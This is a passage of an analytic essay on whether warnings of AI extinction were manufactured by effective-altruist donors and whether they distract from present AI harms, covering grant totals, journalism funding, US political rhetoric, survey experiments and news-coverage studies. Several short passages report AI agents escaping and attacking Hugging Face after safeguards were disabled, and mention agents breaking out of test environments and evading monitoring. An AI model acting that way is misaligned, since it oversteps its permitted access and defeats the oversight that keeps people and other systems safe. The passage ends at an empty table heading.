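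A limit of this kind would do almost nothing to keep small companies out. It would bind the leaders first, and a start-up far below the limit could use the time to catch up. The proposal is more open to Gebru's objection, because it is for an agreement between laboratories, and much would depend on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Brockman's part in it is also awkward, since he proposed limits on AI a few weeks after an election in which he was among the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation.

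He may have changed his mind, or he may want the industry, rather than a legislature, to set the limits. A bill to turn the accord's audits into law would help show which is true, because the companies have already agreed to the audits and would find it hard to object to the cost. Any that still lobbied against the bill would confirm Gebru's suspicion. If the companies supported it and accepted penalties for violations, her charge would be much harder to maintain.

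## The argument that donors built a campaign of fear

Like AI companies, a few rich donors pay to influence the debate. They fund much of the research, advocacy, journalism and film-making that warns of extinction. Some critics argue that most of the groups giving these warnings depend on the donors and would be far quieter without them. If they are right, the number of organisations giving warnings isn't good evidence that many people have independently concluded that AI is dangerous. Some also say the donors set out to frighten the public.

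### From half a billion dollars to a billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology, has spent years tracing the existential-risk movement's funding. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published by Techdirt in April 2023, she accused parts of the movement of "Panic-as-a-Business". She thought the worst alarmists were selling panic itself, while Sam Altman at least used apocalyptic talk to sell real products.

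That December, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt added up grants listed on effective altruist organisations' websites and in public databases, and concluded that these organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the rest mainly from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Her total excludes grants for work on privacy, fairness, jobs and disinformation.

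She also looked at who funded the groups behind the two open letters of 2023. Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money, and the center published the extinction statement. She wrote that nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's money came from Elon Musk, but this is misleading. The figure matches a calculation in her April article, where Musk's foundation gave 3.5 million euros of a 4-million-euro budget for 2021. That same year, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute tokens then worth about $665 million.

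Donors who pay for a letter aren't necessarily paying the people who sign it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, didn't need a grant from the Center for AI Safety. Weiss-Blatt has a better point about the letter asking for a six-month pause. Many people signed it because of other worries about AI, so its long list of names exaggerated how many signatories feared extinction.

By November 2025 her estimate had passed $1 billion, and her map of the movement included hundreds of organisations. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, suggests that her figure is plausible but now too low. It puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million, nearly three quarters of the total for all the funders it lists. That total is roughly $550 million, with some double counting. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion.

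Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) has always funded causes besides AI. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an employee pointed out that it had given far more to global health than to AI. But AI safety's share is growing. It was around 40% of Coefficient's giving in 2025 and could be half in 2026.

Steven Pinker responded to the half-billion figure that the money could have saved 100,000 people from malaria, at $5,000 a life. He was objecting to waste rather than manufactured fear. Those 100,000 people are roughly a thousandth of a percent of everyone alive, so by effective altruists' own reasoning, the grants did more good than mosquito nets only if they lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a thousandth of a percentage point. That is a very small reduction, but nobody can measure whether the grants achieved it.

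### A film and some fellowships

Connecting a grant to something the public sees is harder. Weiss-Blatt tried to do so for *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that reached cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether AI will end the world. Weiss-Blatt (2026) objects in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that Roher lets Eliezer Yudkowsky and others predict extinction almost unchallenged.

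She also criticises the film's treatment of Tristan Harris, who co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. Roher and Tyrell present Harris as standing between people alarmed by AI and people enthusiastic about it, and end the film with his call to action. But Weiss-Blatt reports that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The producers have said that Harris approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that his presentation "The AI Dilemma" persuaded them to make their next film about AI.

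A campaigner with money from the institute therefore helped bring about the film, and viewers might have wanted to know that. This doesn't show that the institute paid for the film or chose its contents. Roher also interviewed Altman, Demis Hassabis, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, as well as prominent critics of the extinction story such as Timnit Gebru. The grant's stated purpose is more revealing than its size, because it means the institute was paying for people in the movement to coordinate what they said.

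Donors' money has also reached Congress. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) relays some of the details. Open Philanthropy's website said the fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives. Experts told Politico that an AI takeover was far too speculative to worry about when facial recognition was already misidentifying Black people.

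Outside groups have long paid for experts to work in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has placed scientists there since the 1970s. But Open Philanthropy had firm views on the subject its fellows were advising on, so legislators have good reason to ask who pays a fellow's salary.

*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the same network, describes a complaint from a researcher on AI and biosecurity that constant repetition was pushing legislators towards a focus on existential risk, and that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. The researcher would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding. One complaint doesn't show how common this fear is. Still, when one funder supplies most of a field's money, people may keep their doubts to themselves even if the funder never threatens anyone.

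### The Tarbell Center and the $7,600 article

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and funds stories about AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 given to the center by 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient gave 89% of that, Tallinn gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000.

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give away at least $10 million more by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that newsrooms could use the money for things like new reporting teams. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and that a second NPR project will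 get $250,000.

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the right-wing newsletter Dossier, calls all this an "influence operation". It claims that Tarbell pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 for every article it funds. It credits Tarbell's public accounts but gives neither the total amount nor the number of articles used to calculate the average. The total is probably what Tarbell has awarded in grants for individual stories, because dividing everything it has received by $7,600 would give about 3,400 articles.

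The cost per article also depends on how many articles come from each grant. If a reporter gets $15,200 and writes two articles, each costs $7,600. If she uses the same grant and the same work to write four shorter articles, each costs $3,800. A grant may also pay for more than writing, because an investigation can take months and involve travel.

We could make journalism about present harms look just as extravagant. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center announces up to $25,000 each for nine journalists to spend ten months investigating AI's effects on their communities. If a fellow published three articles, each could cost over $8,000. The center also has a point of view, as it complains of Big Tech's "extinction narratives" and asks each fellow to plan how the reporting will have an impact.

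Dossier has a stronger argument about editorial control. Tarbell says that its donors have no involvement in the journalism, that an independent panel scores applications, that its staff never see a story before publication, and that every funded article discloses the grant. Dossier replies that Tarbell's staff still decide when the panelists disagree, and that a funder doesn't need to edit articles if it can choose which ones reporters can afford to write. The reply is partly right, and it also applies to the Pulitzer Center. But a funder can choose a topic without dictating the conclusion, and a newspaper's editor can still reject the article.

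Tarbell may have more influence through its fellowship. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, and past hosts include TIME and CBS News. The training could shape what new reporters regard as important, and so what they write afterwards.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher and one of the people who recommended a grant to Tarbell, wrote that its reporters tended to have read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer errors than most. He is not a neutral judge, and it would be more convincing if readers compared funded and unfunded articles on the same subjects without knowing which were which.

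### How the argument became government rhetoric

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He cited Weiss-Blatt's research and called the donors' money "propaganda money". But the more than $1 billion she counted was for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research that most of the public never hears about.

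Conservatives who worried about AI soon faced the same accusation. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a part in the group's origins, and that some of Trump's allies suspected it of being "astroturf", a paid campaign posing as a popular one. Sacks made a similar charge. Supporters deserved to know about those origins, but Bannon had attacked Silicon Valley for years and had no obvious need for effective altruists' money.

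In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". About a year later, Trump administration officials were reconsidering because of a powerful new model, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

In September, after the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown, the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. An account of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, described the ideology behind the push for AI safety as "pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On 16 September a second post showed Trump with his fist raised and a caption saying that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur,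 2026, *P(doom)*). Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

A memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that the adviser blamed effective altruism for having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". The memo also names Dario and Daniela Amodei as having built the movement's network. Neither identifies as an effective altruist, but Daniela, who is Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

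By this stage the accusation had little to do with Weiss-Blatt's evidence. She had counted grants, which others can check, while the memo's author mostly attacked the movement's values. Effective altruists' views on shrimp, for example, have no bearing on whether donors manufactured the fear of AI. The Future of Life Institute's funding also counts against the claim of a left-wing plot. The institute started in earnest in 2015 with $10 million from Musk, who later became the largest donor to Trump's 2024 election effort.

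Left-wing critics see the same donors as oligarchs. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays "oddball drone bloggers" vast sums to study the danger of superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into people. The joke captures how money can turn enthusiasts into experts, but it works only because the danger is absurd, and the two sides disagree about whether the danger from AI is absurd.

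### Whether the money made the believers

Defenders mostly accept that a few donors fund much of the work, but they dispute the conclusions critics draw from this. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the fact that wealthy people agree a risk is serious is no reason to doubt that it is.

Donors who worry about AI also tend to fund researchers who already share that worry, so the people they fund would be more alarmed than others even if no grant had ever changed anyone's mind. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute 14 years before the period that Weiss-Blatt's total covers. She also describes Stop AI, a group of Bay Area volunteers who have blockaded OpenAI's offices to prevent extinction. The group has no rich effective altruist backing it, but it is as alarmed as any group that has one.

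Money affects how many people can work on a problem full time. When asked whether AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this infrastructure "clearly would not exist" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Critics are therefore right that the field would be much smaller without its donors. But donor-funded experts can still make discoveries, and the attack happened regardless of who investigated it.

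The donors and the groups they fund don't all want the same thing. According to the bulletin, Tallinn favours speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. Open Philanthropy has taken a more technical approach and funded alignment research at AI companies that other groups in the network want to stop. Adelstein called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. Weiss-Blatt insists that it is top-down rather than grassroots. Both could be right, since one donor can fund groups that agree on little except how serious the danger is.

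The donors also have a lot to lose if AI companies fail. Austin Chen, who founded the grant-making platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). TNW, a technology news site, points out that safety money from founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all comes from the same few companies.

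These donors would make themselves poorer by paying to frighten the public into stopping AI. Dossier argues instead that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares give him a reason to want regulation that keeps competitors out. A simpler worry, nearly the opposite of Sacks's, is that groups which depend on money from Anthropic's shareholders will hesitate to criticise Anthropic, and so sound less alarmed than they are.

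### The same year's money on each side

The movement's critics have funders as well. Foundations support AI ethics research, and the Center for Data Innovation, which Weiss-Blatt quotes on media panics, belongs to a think tank whose supporters include Google and Microsoft. Defenders often add that the AI industry has far more money than the people who warn about it. For 2025 the sums look roughly like this:

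| Source of money | Amount in 2025 | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| All funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | $550 million | Research, training, policy work and advocacy |
| Coefficient Giving alone (included above) | $400 million | The same |
| Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network | $100 million to start with | Elections |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Around $400 billion in capital spending | Mostly data centres |

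Defenders are right that the industry has much more money, but they haven't shown that it spends more on changing people's minds about AI. Its spending on data centres, for example, isn't meant to persuade anyone. AI safety donors gave more than five times as much in 2025 as the industry's largest political network started with, but it is unknown how much of that money paid for persuasion. Redwood, which mainly does technical research, received a grant equal to 9% of Coefficient's total. The table also leaves out other ways companies can persuade people, such as advertising and lobbying.

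Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is still underfunded compared with work on other large risks. It estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risks in 2023, at least 16 times the AI safety total for 2025. Large grants are normal for a cause like this, although AI safety funding depends more heavily on one couple than climate funding does.

### What disclosure would settle

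Critics can look up many of the grants, because Open Philanthropy publishes a list with amounts and purposes. For example, it recommended $130,000 for ETH Zürich to test whether AI agents can devise attacks on other systems' defences, and $212,510 for a website that explains AI risk scenarios to policymakers and researchers. Only the website is meant to inform policy. Sorting the whole list this way would give a rough idea of how much of Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars paid for persuasion.

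The bulletin's $400 million covers only Coefficient's published grants. Other grants are private, and Longview Philanthropy, which directed about $60 million in 2025, mostly advises individual donors. Publishing the private grants and their conditions would show how dependent the field is on Moskovitz and his wife, and whether funders had asked for a particular message. Donors could also list their shares in AI companies to show who would gain or lose from a slowdown.

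Tarbell could settle much of the argument about its grants by releasing the proposals it rejected, with the names removed. If good proposals for sceptical stories had regularly lost to weaker proposals about catastrophe, Dossier would be right about selection. If not, the size of the grants wouldn't matter much.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists should tell readers how much rationalists and effective altruists shape the discussion of AI risk. That seems fair, provided journalists are equally open about experts whose money comes from AI companies. Newton, the co-host of *Machine Gods*, already tells readers of his newsletter, Platformer, that his fiancé works at Anthropic. His podcast's audience should also know about the $480,000 from Tarbell.

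## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The time and money that journalists, legislators and donors spend on extinction risk could have gone to harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru told Wired in September 2026 that talk of extinction was "meant to distract us". The journal Nature had already made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on risk assessment, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

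Lennard thinks talk of extinction is convenient, whatever its motive. She has in mind the harms done by technologies controlled by Elon Musk and Alex Karp, who runs the data and surveillance company Palantir. She adds that schools were banning AI from classrooms when the executives spoke up.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is more concerned with whose suffering counts. In interview extracts collected in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. She was also disappointed by Geoffrey Hinton's publicity after he left Google, telling Fast Company that he "didn't really show up" when Gebru and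 Margaret Mitchell, at a much earlier stage in their careers, were taking risks to challenge the big companies.

Most people who fear extinction aren't asking anyone to delay work on present harms, and extinction would kill poor people too. But Whittaker could still be right that reporters listen to some people's warnings more readily than others'.

### Intention and side effects

Gebru's claim that the talk is "meant" to distract is true only if someone planned the distraction. As with the sales-pitch argument, proving that would take something like an internal message, and her own recollections fit better with distraction as a side effect. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change wouldn't kill every single human, but AI could. Many people in the existential-risk movement rank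 dangers this way, which puts climate change lower without anyone trying to hide it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that deliberate distraction would be risky for a company, because frightened politicians are likely to regulate its current products too. They also cite OpenAI whistleblowers, who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted people to talk about catastrophe had little reason to silence its staff, though it may have wanted to control which risks were discussed. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from inside the movement.

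Other critics don't think anyone planned the distraction. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who has said that existential claims may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball wants laws against dangers including fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes that subvert elections. This version of the argument is easier to defend, but it still needs evidence that talk of extinction reduces the attention these problems get.

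### Whether attention is fixed

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They doubt that the talk causes all four effects, but their main objection is to the second premise, which assumes that attention is fixed and so any attention given to extinction must be taken from present harms.

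Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year about the dangers of AI, all of them about present harms. After a famous researcher warns of extinction, it runs 200 a year, 40 of them about extinction. Present harms have fallen from 100% to 80% of the coverage, so critics who look only at the percentages will think that extinction has displaced them, even though the number of stories about present harms has risen from 100 to 160.

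The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another. That seems plausible for individuals, since someone who learns that companies can't control their AI agents may also trust those companies less with her medical records. Some writers on the left also combine the worries. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies have so much power over the future.

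But some kinds of attention are limited. A front page has one lead story, a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, and a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. Talk of extinction could therefore take news coverage, legislators' time or research money away from present harms even if it doesn't make the public worry less about them.

### The Zurich experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public worry. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research,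 and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with a few lines of text, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

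Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this combined two questions, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for this.

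| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms, from 1 to 5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| The same, from 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, from 1 to 5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| The same, from 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

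The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In February, the headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In June, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read.

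The only result that supports the critics is the drop of 0.42 in May. The drop was about 5% of the length of the scale, which isn't trivial given that the largest rise in fear of catastrophe was 7%. It narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The June experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the May result may well have been chance. But the June experiment didn't repeat the May one exactly, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement rather than one chosen at random.

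These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't quickly push other worries out of people's minds. They don't show what years of such stories would do, because participants read five headlines once and then answered questions. The ratings also let people express as much worry as they liked about everything, whereas a legislator choosing between two hearings has to give something up. Some participants did rank the risks, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

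The control group is another problem. When a newspaper leads with extinction, that story may take the place of one about deepfakes. The control group didn't lose a story in this way, so to imitate an editor's choice, we would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms.

Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

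### News coverage

Most news stories about the harms of AI between January 2022 and October 2024 were not about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from that period, published by outlets in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o to find and summarise the harms, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles. Societal risks came up in 50.6% of articles, risks to legal rights in 32.9%, and existential risks in only 7.24%.

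However, environmental harms got even less coverage than existential ones. Gebru and Lennard both emphasise the damage data centres do, so their complaint fits the coverage of environmental harms better than the coverage of AI's harms in general. This still doesn't show that extinction stories took the space, because editors may have thought readers weren't interested in how much water a data centre uses.

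The same researchers examined six of these countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones reported most on social, economic and environmental harms. A reader's choice of outlet therefore affects which present harms she hears about, regardless of any talk of extinction.

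Both analyses left out paywalled articles, and counting articles gives a short item on an inside page the same weight as a front-page story. Both analyses also end almost two years before Coxon resigned. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts got huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". To find out whether extinction displaced other subjects, researchers would have to compare coverage of present harms just before and just after a big warning, such as the May 2023 statement.

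Ball shares Talia Ringer's complaint that stories about AI agents acting on their own hide the companies' responsibility. Counting articles couldn't test that complaint. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who read only that some agents escaped would miss this. But the frightening version of the story didn't stop California from suing OpenAI over the attack.

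### Legislators' time

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned beforehand that humanity could "lose control of AI completely". The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* objected that AI already poses economic and physical threats, which fall hardest on the most vulnerable people. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. The reply isn't very convincing, because online fraud and the exploitation of data workers also cross borders.

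Outside the summit, politicians did a good deal about present harms. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. In California, Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, and a law on companion chatbots two weeks after signing SB 53. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI.

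Governments have sometimes weakened protections against present harms and extinction risk together. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, he removed both its measures against bias and its reporting rules for powerful models. The European Union's delay to parts of its AI Act is better evidence for the critics, because it postponed rules for systems such as software that screens job applicants but left the duties on developers of powerful general models in force. Even so, the EU acted mainly because it was worried about competitiveness.

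These examples don't show how much time legislators spent, since a law may have taken one afternoon or two years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Someone could test this by counting the hearings, committee staff and parliamentary questions devoted to extinction and to present harms before and after 2023.

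### Research money and careers

AI safety donors gave about $550 million in 2025. That October, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve people's interests. That averages $100 million a year. Humanity AI isn't the only source of money for work on present harms, but the comparison suggests that AI safety has richer donors.

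AI safety may not have taken money from work on AI's present harms. If Dustin Moskovitz stopped funding work on extinction, he would probably give more to global health, the other large cause he supports, rather than to audits of facial recognition. So the people most likely to have lost out are those who would have received mosquito nets, which is Steven Pinker's complaint rather than Gebru's or Whittaker's.

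Researchers' time is limited too, since someone who spends ten years on alignment can't spend them investigating biased software. Even so, fear of losing control of AI doesn't dominate the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who chose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. The question covered only 2025 to 2030, though, which probably favoured harms that are already happening.

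### Turner's and Piper's replies

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, though he still considers extinction the greater danger. His example shows that someone can rank extinction first and still act on other harms, but one case isn't evidence of how most people in the movement behave.

The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that the supposedly neglected harms keep changing. If critics name a new one whenever an old one gets attention, no evidence could refute their claim of neglect. Critics can reply that the harms change because the technology does. When *Gender Shades* came out in 2018, nobody needed to worry about teenagers confiding in chatbots. Critics could answer Piper's objection by choosing a harm in advance and saying how much coverage or money would be enough.

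Piper also argues that self-improving AI would make the present harms worse, which seems likely for many of them. If AI improved much faster, people who lost their jobs would have less time to retrain, and regulators would have less time to understand one product before the next replaced it. Conversely, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. A country full of fake videos, for instance, might respond badly to a pandemic.

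### Rules that serve both concerns

A duty to report incidents could help with both kinds of danger, but only if the definition of an incident covers both. California's SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe. A developer must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is hurt as a result, but not a wrongful arrest that follows a facial recognition error. A broader law would help more people, but it would also send many more reports to the same officials.

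Outside auditors with access to a company's models can check both whether the models treat job applicants unfairly and whether they try to evade monitoring. Researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction risk both want that access, which companies have been reluctant to give. But auditors have limited time, and whoever writes their instructions will decide which tests come first.

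Liability law is better suited to present harms than to extinction. If a biased program denies a woman a loan, she can sue, but after an extinction no one would be left to sue. Lawsuits could still reduce the risk of extinction if they made companies pay for smaller accidents with the same causes, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment.

Preventing extinction and addressing present harms compete as goals when a law applies only to the most expensive models. People who fear losing control of AI mainly want to regulate the most capable systems, and training cost is a rough measure of capability. A program that rejects prospective tenants may cost very little to build, so a threshold of $100 million, like the one in SB 1047, would not cover it. When Newsom vetoed that bill, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

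Open models are another source of conflict, because researchers who study bias want to download and inspect models, while people who worry about misuse would rather keep the weights of the most powerful ones private. Swoboda and colleagues, who find the distraction argument largely unsupported, also admit that there may be trade-offs in how companies train their models. Removing biased and abusive material from the training data could reduce some present harms, but on some accounts of how AI might escape control, it would do nothing to prevent that. A company with only one team to spare would then have to choose which problem to work on.

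## How much of the public's fear the movement caused

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them. David Sacks says donors manufactured the public's distrust. To prove this, he would have to show that the existential-risk movement changed what people think, not just that it spent money or got into the news.

### What "manufactured" would mean

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). In a moral panic, people come to see some group or condition as a threat to society and react out of proportion to the harm. Cohen studied the fights between two groups of British teenagers, the mods and the rockers, at seaside towns in 1964. The fights did little damage, but newspapers wrote as if gangs had wrecked the towns, and the police, magistrates and politicians reacted to what they read.

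"Threat inflation" is a similar idea from the study of foreign policy. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer use the term for attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. The usual example is the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003, which relied on weapons that inspectors never found. A moral panic can happen without anyone planning it, but threat inflation requires someone who is trying to frighten people, which is what Sacks alleges.

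Critics who say the movement manufactured the public's fear are claiming that it caused the fear, that it meant to, and that the fear is greater than the danger justifies. Nobody disputes that campaigners want people to worry, since they say so openly, as campaigners against drunk driving do. But "manufactured" suggests that they also knowingly exaggerated.

Polls can't show whether the public's fear is excessive, because that depends on how large the risk is. YouGov (2026) found in April that 18% of Americans were very concerned that AI would end the human race. That share is surprisingly low if Evan Hubinger is right that the chance of this happening within a decade is over 10%, and far too high if the chance is negligible. Anyone who calls the fear a panic is therefore assuming that the risk is low.

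The claim about cause is also ambiguous, because the movement might have created a fear in people who had none, amplified a fear they already had, or given them words for it. Suppose a woman expects to lose her job to AI and distrusts the people building it. She then sees Jacob Coxon on the news and tells a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity. She may be more frightened than before, or she may just have found a stronger way to express the same distrust.

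### What Americans have told pollsters

Fear of AI was common before most of the donors' money arrived, which is evidence against the charge that the movement created it. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence. By January 2023, two months before the letter calling for a six-month pause, 55% were. The movement may still have influenced the 2015 figure, because Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both recently made headlines by warning about AI.

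Good long-running poll series on attitudes to AI are scarce, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. One of the few that start before ChatGPT comes from Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research. Its poll asks people to choose between a statement about AI's "tremendous potential" and one about its "significant risks". The most detailed series comes from the Pew Research Center, whose *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports six years of answers to one question. YouGov has the best series on extinction. Two others ask whether AI does more harm than good. Bentley University and Gallup run one, and Semafor gives its recent figures. The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

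| Series | What people said | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
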